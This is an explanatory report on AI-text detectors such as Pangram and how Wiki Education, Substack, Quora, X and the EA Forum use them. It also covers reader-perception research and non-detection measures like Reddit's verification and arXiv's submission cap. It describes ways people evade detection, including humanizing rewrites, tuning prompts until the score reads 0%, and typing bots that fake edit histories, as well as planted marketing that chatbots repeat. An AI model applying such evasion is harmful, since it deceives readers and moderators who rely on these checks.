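Francesco Salvi and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, Robert Cummings of the University of Mississippi and Sage Ross of Wiki Education have since tracked AI use in the student programme term by term. In their preliminary results, which Wiki Education reported in both updates, Pangram classified all the tested student edits from 2015 until ChatGPT's release as human. The flagged share of students' contributions then rose to a peak in spring 2025 and fell to just above 10% after the alerts began. This is higher than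 5% because it measures contributions instead of people, and most flagged text is on practice pages.

The timing fits Wiki Education's explanation, but the figures count how often Pangram flagged text, not how much text was AI-written. Students who get an email each time Pangram flags their work have a reason to disguise AI text and a way to learn which disguises work. In Ren and colleagues' spring 2026 test, Pangram also missed most of the text from a new OpenAI model, so it may have missed some of that term's AI text. Pangram provided its service for free, and Wiki Education would like a similar system to check every edit on Wikipedia. The results may still be right, but an independent trial that gave alerts to only some classes would be more convincing.

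Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses. Much of that text could be disguised, since more than 96% of the AI rewrites in Karr and colleagues' study evaded both Pangram and GPTZero after a tool made them look more human. Wiki Education is therefore also looking for software to automatically compare claims with their sources, which would find unsupported sentences whether or not a detector flagged them.

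## What happens when platforms and readers run a detector on posts?

Wiki Education checks flagged text against its sources. Substack, where writers publish newsletters and can charge for subscriptions, shows Pangram's result to any reader who asks, without a similar check, and the reader decides what to think of the writer. Other sites use a detector to screen posts or label them for everyone. In experiments, people usually think less of a writer once they believe AI wrote the text.

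### Substack's scan

Since July 21, 2026, Substack's readers have been able to scan a text for an estimate of how much of it AI wrote. According to Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026), the scan covers posts, comments, replies and notes, which are short posts in Substack's social feed. The text must have more than 100 words and have been published after Substack announced the feature. Only the reader who asks for the scan sees the result.

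Authors have four ways to respond:

- They can scan a draft before publishing it.
- They can switch off scanning for a post, in which case readers see a notice that AI detection is unavailable.
- They can report and remove a result that they believe is mistaken.
- They can write a "How I make this" statement about their use of AI, which appears whenever someone scans their work.

At first, authors had to scan a post themselves before they could switch off scanning. Substack dropped that requirement within days, after complaints. In haverin's *This is the Line*, Stuart Miller, who switched off scanning, objected that authors still have to switch it off for every post because there is no setting for a whole newsletter. A Substack spokesperson told 404 Media that the tools don't affect how readers discover posts (*Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*).

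Substack reported in a follow-up post that many publishers were using the tools, but it didn't give the number of scans, disputes or removed results. The number of disputes wouldn't show the error rate, because authors who used AI can dispute a correct result.

### Best's case and the critics'

Chris Best, Substack's chief executive, announced the scan in a post called "Against Claudefishing", a play on catfishing, or deceiving someone online with a false identity. Best objects to the deception. McPhee (2026) reports in *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature* that he sees the problem as "a mismatch between a reader's expectation and reality", above all when readers give their attention to something with no human thought behind it. He doesn't oppose AI assistance, and Substack's own staff use AI. He told Weinreich (2026), for *Substack's new AI-detection feature has divided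 its community*, that even creators who use AI heavily fear that a flood of low-effort text will devalue their work.

Some writers welcomed the scan. Sam Kriss, who has a popular newsletter on culture and politics, told Weinreich that platforms will survive only if they can guarantee readers that a person wrote what they are reading. Sarah Fay, who teaches creative writing, argued that a writer's voice comes from editing, so writers who leave it to AI skip one of the most important parts of the work.

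Critics think the scan puts honest writers under suspicion. Sam Illingworth, a professor in Scotland who writes about when to use AI, summed up their objection as "guilty until proven human". Substack's writers depend on paying subscribers, so a false flag could cost them income. Monica Hebert, a 70-year-old writer who uses AI, objected that even a correct result leaves out what matters most, which is who had the original thought, lived through the experience or rejected the first draft.

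Illingworth also told Weinreich that Pangram looks for predictable, structured phrases and is therefore biased against non-native speakers and neurodivergent people. That description fits older perplexity detectors better than Pangram, and recent tests on longer texts have found little sign of bias against non-native speakers. But the newsletter Tech Trenches points out that nobody has run similar tests on feed posts of about 150 words, which Substack's readers can now scan.

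Hebert objects to AI authorship, while the scan estimates AI wording. Authors can explain the difference in a "How I make this" statement, though readers have to take it on trust. One author wrote that English was not their first language and that AI shaped their prose but "never the substance".

The percentage is also easy to misread. According to Tech Trenches, Pangram 3.3, the version current at launch, divided a text into segments of roughly 150 to 350 words and gave each a single verdict. The day before the launch, Pangram's Max Spero acknowledged that 50 AI-written words could cause a whole 200-word segment to be labeled "AI", and said the company planned to change the design. Suppose a 1,000-word post has four equal segments and a model wrote 50 words in each of two. AI wrote 10% of the post, but if Pangram flags both segments, the reader may see 50%.

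### What a disabled scan suggests

Tech Trenches calls the notice that detection is unavailable "its own kind of verdict". Whether readers should treat the notice as a verdict depends on who turns scanning off.

Suppose that AI wrote 200 of 1,000 posts and people wrote the other 800. If users switch off scanning for half the AI posts and 5% of the human ones, readers will see the notice on 100 AI posts and 40 human ones. About 71% of the posts with a notice are then AI-generated, compared with 20% of all posts, so a reader has some reason for suspicion. But if users switch off scanning for 20% of the human posts instead of 5%, perhaps because they object to detectors in principle, the notice appears on 160 human posts and the AI share of posts with a notice falls to 38%.

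Writers who object to the scan protect one another from suspicion when many of them refuse it. If only a few refuse, they look much like people with something to hide. Substack hasn't said how many authors have switched the scan off, so readers can't tell whether refusal is common or rare.

### Quora, X and the EA Forum

According to TBPN Digest's *Pangram Labs' AI slop detector goes viral* (2026), the question-and-answer site Quora enforces a ban on AI content by running most submissions through Pangram before readers judge them. The article summarises an interview with Spero, so this is Pangram's own account. It doesn't mention what Quora does with flagged posts or whether the posters can appeal.

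Pangram also labels posts on sites that have not adopted its detector. On December 29, 2025, it launched a bot on X that publicly flags AI-generated posts. Pangram normally needs 75 words for reliable detection, but it accepts fewer for the bot because posts on X are short. Detectors are least reliable on short text, so the bot risks publicly mislabeling posts. Pangram's browser extension shows its labels only to the person who installed it. Pangram eventually wants an extension that hides AI-generated posts automatically, as an ad blocker hides ads.

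The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in how to do the most good, publicly labels posts for AI-generated text. Under a policy that the EA Forum (2026) introduced on July 3, software runs each new post through Pangram and assigns one of four categories: no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators chose broad categories to avoid depending on the exact score, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can see the label while the post is a draft and can ask the moderators to reconsider it.

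The forum had previously asked authors to disclose AI use. Some people added unnecessary disclosures, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming they had edited it substantially. The moderators had been checking disclosures with Pangram and called it "remarkably accurate", but gave no figures.

| System | Who sees the result | What the author can do | What a false flag could cost |
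|---|---|---|---|
| Substack's scan | The reader who asks | Switch off scanning, or report and remove the result | A reader's trust or a paid subscription |
| Quora's screening | Quora | Unknown | Possibly the post or the account |
| Pangram's bot on X | Anyone who sees the reply | Deny it in public; no formal appeal reported | Public embarrassment |
| Pangram's browser extension | The person who installed it | Very little, since the author may not know | A reader who skips the post |
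| EA Forum's labels | Everyone who opens the post | Check the draft, or appeal to moderators | Readers who avoid labelled posts |

A result shown only to the reader does less damage than a public one, but it is harder to correct. An author on the EA Forum can see a wrong label and ask a person to remove it. If a reader's browser extension makes the same mistake, the author may lose readers without finding out why.

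### False accusations and changed habits

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client and received an email saying that several detectors had flagged it as AI-generated. McGraw told NPR that she had written all of it herself (*Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, 2026). The client paid her for the sample work but hired someone else to write the book proposal. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the detectors, but the client told NPR that the choice came down to experience and fit.

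This is typical of the evidence on false accusations, which usually depends on the writer's word. Freddie deBoer, whose essay Pangram judged both AI and human, couldn't prove his case either. In the case of the Caine Prize winner, The Week's *Pangram* (2026) leaves open whether to believe the author or the detector. A false positive is clear only when the text is too old for AI to have written it. The science blogger Janelle Shane found one in late 2022, when a detector rated a passage from her 2019 book as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. But she was testing the detector, and nobody had accused her of using AI.

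*Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) counted 108 Reddit posts by students who said they had been falsely accused of cheating with AI, and 33 by students who had cheated and been caught. The posts about false accusations drew 4,893 comments, about 45 each, and the others drew 126, about 4 each. These counts don't measure how common false accusations are, because students who feel wronged have more reason to post and nobody verified their claims. They do suggest that stories of false accusations attract far more attention than stories of correct ones.

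Some writers have changed their style to avoid suspicion. McGraw has given up certain words, sentence patterns and the em dash, and sometimes leaves out a comma, hoping the inconsistency will look human. Alex Kirshner, a journalist who does use AI, wrote in Slate that he runs his work through Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences so they would pass, as The Week reports.

McGraw's changes may do more to reassure human readers than to change a detector's result. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that detectors weigh patterns across a whole text, so one dash or word doesn't necessarily decide the result. Kirshner's method is more likely to work on a detector, because he can see the score change. But it also works for people who want to pass off AI text as their own. Spero acknowledged in the TBPN interview that users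 were already adjusting their prompts until Pangram returned 0%. Substack's draft scan lets both kinds of writer check the score and revise.

Editors can limit the harm from mistakes by keeping their suspicions private. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, had to close submissions temporarily in February 2023, after they had doubled from about 1,100 a month in 2021. He doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he told NPR. A wrongly rejected writer still loses a sale, but can send the story elsewhere without having been publicly accused.

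### What readers think of a writer they believe used AI

In 2019, before ChatGPT, Jakesch and colleagues found that people trusted online profiles less if they thought the profiles were AI-generated. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues later tested something close to Substack's percentage in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025).

Researchers asked 261 people in Japan to read texts ranging from encyclopedia entries to apology letters. GPT-4o had written all the texts, with minor human corrections. Participants first rated the supposed author without hearing about AI. The researchers then told them that some percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, was "generated or edited by AI", highlighted those sentences, and asked for new ratings.

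As the reported percentage of AI text rose, participants rated the author lower on trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. They also became less interested in future contact with the author. Trust and likability fell most for personal messages, such as letters of thanks or encouragement. One participant questioned the sincerity of an apology after hearing that AI had contributed 10% of it. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant. Some participants who were told that a text was 0% AI thought better of its author, so a favourable scan may help a writer.

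The text was the same both times, so a difference in quality can't explain the lower ratings. But asking people to rate the same author again right after the news may have encouraged them to change their answers. The researchers also presented the percentage as a fact, and readers who know that detectors make mistakes might react less strongly.

People who use AI lose more trust when someone else reveals it, for instance with a detector, than when they disclose it themselves, as Schilke explains in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. *The transparency dilemma*, by Schilke and Reimann, reports that people trusted others less after they disclosed AI use, whether voluntarily or because they had to. Trust fell even when the person said that AI had only proofread the text. According to Verdict, the project included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people.

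These results give Substack's authors conflicting incentives. Authors who used AI and expect readers to scan their posts should lose less trust by disclosing it in a "How I make this" statement than by being caught, but those who expect no scans lose the least by saying nothing. Authors who used no AI have nothing to disclose, and a false flag may look the same to readers as a correct one.

Suspicion can have a similar effect without any label. Tech Trenches describes an experiment in which Haoran Chu and colleagues showed invented college applications to 644 Americans. Participants more often suspected international students of using AI, especially if the writing sounded machine-made. When they attributed a text to AI, they rated the applicant lower on competence, sociability, morality and future success.

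People may also lower their opinion of a message without concluding that its sender is dishonest. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that readers consider messages with an AI label less informative about the sender's moral character. When the researchers asked why a man had used AI in a message, most reasons concerned his ability, such as needing help with words or being lazy. Only 9 of 145 concerned poor character or a lack of warmth.

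There is less evidence from real decisions. Isley and colleagues found that AI improved admissions essays, particularly their mechanics, but that staff could often recognise AI-written essays and appear to have penalised them. The researchers adjusted for hundreds of details from the applications, though applicants who used AI may still have differed in ways their applications didn't show.

### When nobody notices the AI

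Undetected AI text can make readers trust its author more. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to write paragraphs on political questions. An AI model then wrote another version from each person's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the person could edit this version. People preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

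Other participants read the paragraphs without being told that AI might be involved. AI assistance made the writers seem more confident, better educated and more extreme in their opinions. The odds that a reader would take the writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high with AI assistance.

To measure trust, the researchers gave each of 802 readers 20 pence and asked how much they would pass to a paragraph's author. The author would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. On average, readers passed on 1.56 pence more when the author had used AI. The difference was 0.58 pence when AI had barely changed the impression the writer made, and 2.49 pence when the change was large. In a separate experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions slightly further, by 1.41 points on a 100-point scale.

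These were single encounters with strangers' political opinions, so the effect may differ on a forum where people know one another. Still, the results help explain why someone who struggles with English would use AI. It may make readers think better of them, though readers who notice it may think worse of them.

The extra trust may not last if readers later find out about the AI use. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long et al. found that readers of professional-quality health messages didn't suspect undisclosed AI, but trusted the source substantially less once they learned of it. This supports Best's claim that people mind having been misled.

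The effect on trust across a whole community is much less clear. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) cites research suggesting that suspicion of AI use can reduce trust between people whether or not anyone used it. Best expects a scan to restore confidence, and Illingworth expects it to spread suspicion. A scan could do both, since a reader might trust a cleared post more and an unscanned one less. The experiments measured reactions to individual texts and authors, so they don't show how scans affect trust across a community. Substack could test this by offering the scan to a random half of its readers and comparing how often each half accuses writers of using AI, comments on posts and renews paid subscriptions.

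## What can a community do that does not depend on detecting AI text?

A community can deal with many of the problems it blames on AI text, such as disguised advertising, floods of posts and unsupported claims, without determining whether AI wrote a post. Wikipedia's editors do this when they check sources instead of style. Other sites look at how an account behaves, ask for proof that a person runs it, limit how much anyone can submit, or ask users how they wrote a text. All of these measures miss some AI text and burden some people who never use AI.

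### Judging what an account does

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini often cite Reddit, so they may repeat a favourable comment planted there by a company as a customer's honest opinion. According to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), Reddit responded by using automated systems to examine accounts from the moment they are created, and language models to look for coordinated behaviour and artificial hype that older systems missed.

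Reddit reported in July 2026 that every day its systems block 23 million views of spam, catch about 25,000 posts and comments, and cancel nearly 2 million fake votes (Engadget, *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*).

These are the company's own figures, and outsiders can't check them. Blocked views never happened, so Reddit must have estimated their number. Steve Huffman, the chief executive, gave the same figures for views and votes in June, but PPC Land notes that his post did not explain in detail how the systems work. News reports also disagree about the comparison period for the drop in spam. Engadget reported that users saw 20% less spam in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous three months, while The Star reported that they saw 20% less than a year earlier.

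Reddit says it caught more spam because its tools got better, not because there was much more spam to catch. A higher count could also include more mistakes, and the published figures include no error rate. If 1% of the 25,000 posts and comments caught each day were honest, that would be 250 mistakes a day.

The main advantage of judging behaviour is that much of the evidence doesn't depend on writing style. A hundred new accounts that praise the same supplement and vote for one another look suspicious even if people typed every word. Plain or formulaic English isn't suspicious by itself, although wording may still affect the language models Reddit uses to detect hype. People are more likely to get into trouble for acting like spammers, for example by posting links to their own project in ten places as soon as they join a forum.

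A regular member who pastes in one ChatGPT answer a week does nothing unusual and will probably go unnoticed. Determined marketers adapt. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM helps brands get mentioned by chatbots, told Bloomberg that Reddit had removed some of the company's posts, and that the answer was to keep publishing new ones. Some of Ahmed's customers have also created their own subreddits (Reddit forums), which makes them the moderators there.

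### Asking for proof of a person

In March 2026, Reddit announced that it would ask some accounts to prove that a human runs them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the checks are for "rare" cases in which an account shows signs of automated posting. Reddit may restrict an account that fails. The announcement also introduced an "App" label for bots that follow the rules, according to PPC Land (2026).

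Reddit started with methods that work on the user's own device, such as Apple's Face ID or a passkey, a login credential that the owner usually unlocks with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. These checks are a serious obstacle for someone running thousands of unattended accounts, but they don't stop a verified person from pasting in a chatbot's answer. In 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview as an experiment, and they could presumably have passed these checks because there were people behind the accounts.

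Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports that Reddit's verification focuses on whether accounts represent real people, and that each community sets its own standards for AI-generated content. For r/AskHistorians, a verified account is therefore weak evidence that the member wrote an answer themselves.

The main objection to verifying users is privacy. Huffman promised that Reddit would not learn a user's real identity from the check, and that an outside verification company would not learn the user's Reddit name or activity. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes a statement that the aim is to confirm that there is a person behind the account, "not who that person is". But the options Reddit is considering include biometric checks and government ID. Reddit says it would rather avoid ID, though age-verification laws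 may require it in the UK, Australia and some US states.

Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* quotes Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian, who agreed that something had to be done about bots but didn't know "how to sell face-scanning to redditors". Someone who posts about an illness or a violent partner has a lot to lose if a verification company breaks its promise or has a data breach. If that person refuses the check, Reddit may restrict their account because it looked automated, even though they are human.

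Stronger verification would make the privacy problem worse. A simple check, such as unlocking a phone, doesn't stop one person from running several accounts, because they can repeat it for each account. To prevent that, the system would have to recognise the same person each time, which means keeping some record that links the accounts.

Reddit has not announced that everyone must submit to the checks, though one Slashdot reader wondered how long it would be before they had to. In October, Reddit said it would require all visitors to log in, including those who only read the site. According to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026), a key reason was to curb automated traffic and unauthorised copying of its content.

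### Limiting how much each person can submit

arXiv, an online archive where scientists share papers before peer review, allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research is good enough. Its problem is volume. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and that volunteer moderators restricted only the few people who went well beyond it. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Those 40,363 papers also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

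Since October 1, 2026, each person has been able to submit at most two papers per calendar month. The limit applies across all subjects, and rejected papers count toward it, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), who summarised the rules on a social network for mathematicians. Another limit, of three papers under consideration at once, had existed since 2024.

The cap is meant to divide moderators' time more fairly. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers. As a result, good papers could wait days or weeks. A cap deals with this without anyone deciding whether AI wrote a paper. It works equally well against "salami papers", in which researchers spread one study over several articles, with or without AI.

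Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,152 submissions in the first month of the cap, another record. That was 4.4% more than in September, or about 1% more per day, since October is a day longer. The total workload didn't fall under the cap, but this doesn't prove that the cap failed, because submissions might have risen further without it.

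Limiting how many papers each person can submit per month might barely reduce the total. Suppose that 1,000 of the 40,000 papers submitted each month come from 200 people who send five apiece. A limit of two would remove 600 papers, or 1.5%. Submissions have been growing by about 3% a month on average, so new papers would replace them in about two weeks. The limit could still help everyone else if those 600 papers had been taking up an unusually large share of the moderators' time.

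The limit is also easy to get around. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), a science blogger, expects large collaborations to have co-authors take turns submitting. It doesn't affect someone who writes two worthless papers a month.

Submission limits burden honest people who work fast. Avasthi (2026), a biologist, objects that moderators' available time now determines how much science enters the record. With AI tools and automated laboratories, a researcher can get from one question to the next in days, and Avasthi argues that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. A rejected paper also uses up half of the author's monthly allowance, so a moderator's mistake does more harm. Avasthi's own post was mixed text. Claude organised the arguments into a draft, and Avasthi revised it and disclosed Claude's role.

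### Asking how someone wrote a text

A community that bans AI authorship can ask an accused member for drafts or an edit history, as Karr and colleagues recommend for universities. Word processors such as Google Docs can show how a document changed over time. A history that shows someone writing a paragraph, abandoning it and moving a sentence is good evidence of human work. It is suspicious if 800 finished words appear at once, but that doesn't prove AI use, since the writer may have pasted them from another program. For the same reason, the draft counts that Stack Overflow's owner used in 2023 to estimate how many posts were AI-generated would have been risky evidence against any one member.

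Separate drafts are the easiest evidence to fake, because anyone can ask a chatbot for an outline, a rough version and a revision. An edit history takes more effort to fake, because someone typing 40 words a minute needs 10 minutes to retype a 400-word answer and about 17 hours to retype 100 of them. That might discourage a person who wants quick reputation points, but a programmer can write software that types at a human pace and makes a few corrections.

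Honest writers can defend themselves with a draft history only if they wrote in a program that keeps one. Most people type a forum comment straight into the reply box, and some dictate or write on paper. Showing a history to a moderator may also reveal private notes or sentences the writer decided not to publish. Substack's voluntary "How I make this" statements are less of a burden on writers, but readers have to trust them.

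A missing history should therefore count for very little. Suppose a forum suspects 200 members, half of them wrongly. Of the 100 innocent members, 20 can produce a convincing edit history, and 5 of the 100 guilty ones can fake one:

| | Innocent | Guilty | Share innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing history | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| No convincing history | 80 | 95 | 46% |

A convincing history raises the chance that someone is innocent from 50% to 80%, but lacking one lowers it only to 46%. A forum that banned everyone without a convincing history would ban 80 innocent people.

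Evidence of how a post was written can be more useful when the rules allow some AI use. The German historian on r/AskHistorians could post the original German answer below ChatGPT's translation, so that readers who know German could compare them. A cheat could have a chatbot write the German version too, but the historian could show that the translation is faithful with almost no extra work.

### Letting a language model apply the rules

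Moderators who judge posts by their content instead of who wrote them still have to read every post. Reddit's Rules Hub uses a language model to do some of that reading (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). The older tool, AutoModerator, mostly looks for particular words or patterns, while Rules Hub checks whether a post goes against the intent of a rule the moderators wrote. Moderators can set it to flag suspected violations for review, filter them, or remove them automatically.

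Reddit tested the tool with moderators from more than 700 communities. By August 2026 it was available to new subreddits, and Reddit planned to release it more widely later that year. But Reddit said it was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Horne does not report an error rate.

Like an AI detector, Rules Hub can make many mistakes when violations are rare. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 comments a day, of which 20 are insults. If Rules Hub catches 19 of the insults but also flags 3% of the other comments, perhaps because some are jokes, it will flag about 29 innocent comments. About 60% of the comments it flags would be innocent. A moderator who reviews the flagged comments would have 48 to read each day instead of 1,000, but if Rules Hub removes them automatically, the forum would lose about 29 innocent comments a day.

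Moderators can test a Rules Hub rule on old posts before switching it on, and they can read logs of why the tool acted. The test needs to be large, because a rule that makes no mistakes on 300 acceptable old comments could still have a false positive rate of about 1%, which would mean about 10 wrong removals a day on this forum. Rules Hub still depends on detection if the rule is "no AI-generated posts", because the model would have to guess from the text who wrote it, as a detector does.

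### What volunteers can do by themselves

Finding coordinated accounts requires information that volunteers usually can't see, such as how accounts were created and which ones vote together. Verifying that users are human also requires the platform's staff and, often, an outside company. The moderators of r/AskHistorians depended on Reddit's employees to stop an attack by automated accounts. Yet volunteers do much of the other moderation work. According to The Star, community moderators made more than 52% of Reddit's removals of posts and comments in the second half of 2025.

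A community can act on patterns visible in its posts. Moderators of r/biohackers, a large forum about supplements and do-it-yourself biology, discovered that companies were systematically planting promotional content there. Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026) reports that the moderators restricted posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, the products those companies sold. This restriction works against both human-written and AI-written advertising, but members with honest questions about those treatments also lose a place to ask them.

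A posting limit suits a small forum because it needs no special data and lets volunteers plan their time. If 300 members can each start one discussion a week, moderators will have at most about 43 a day to check on average. The limit applies to accounts, though, so a spammer with 50 accounts can start 50 discussions a week. A forum also needs to make new accounts harder to use for spam, for instance by holding a newcomer's first posts for approval.

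A community could also ask an existing member to vouch for each new one. arXiv has had a similar rule since January 2026, when it stopped accepting an academic email address alone and began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. The requirement is hardest on people who don't know any members yet, and a small forum that depends on strangers with good questions may lose more than it gains.
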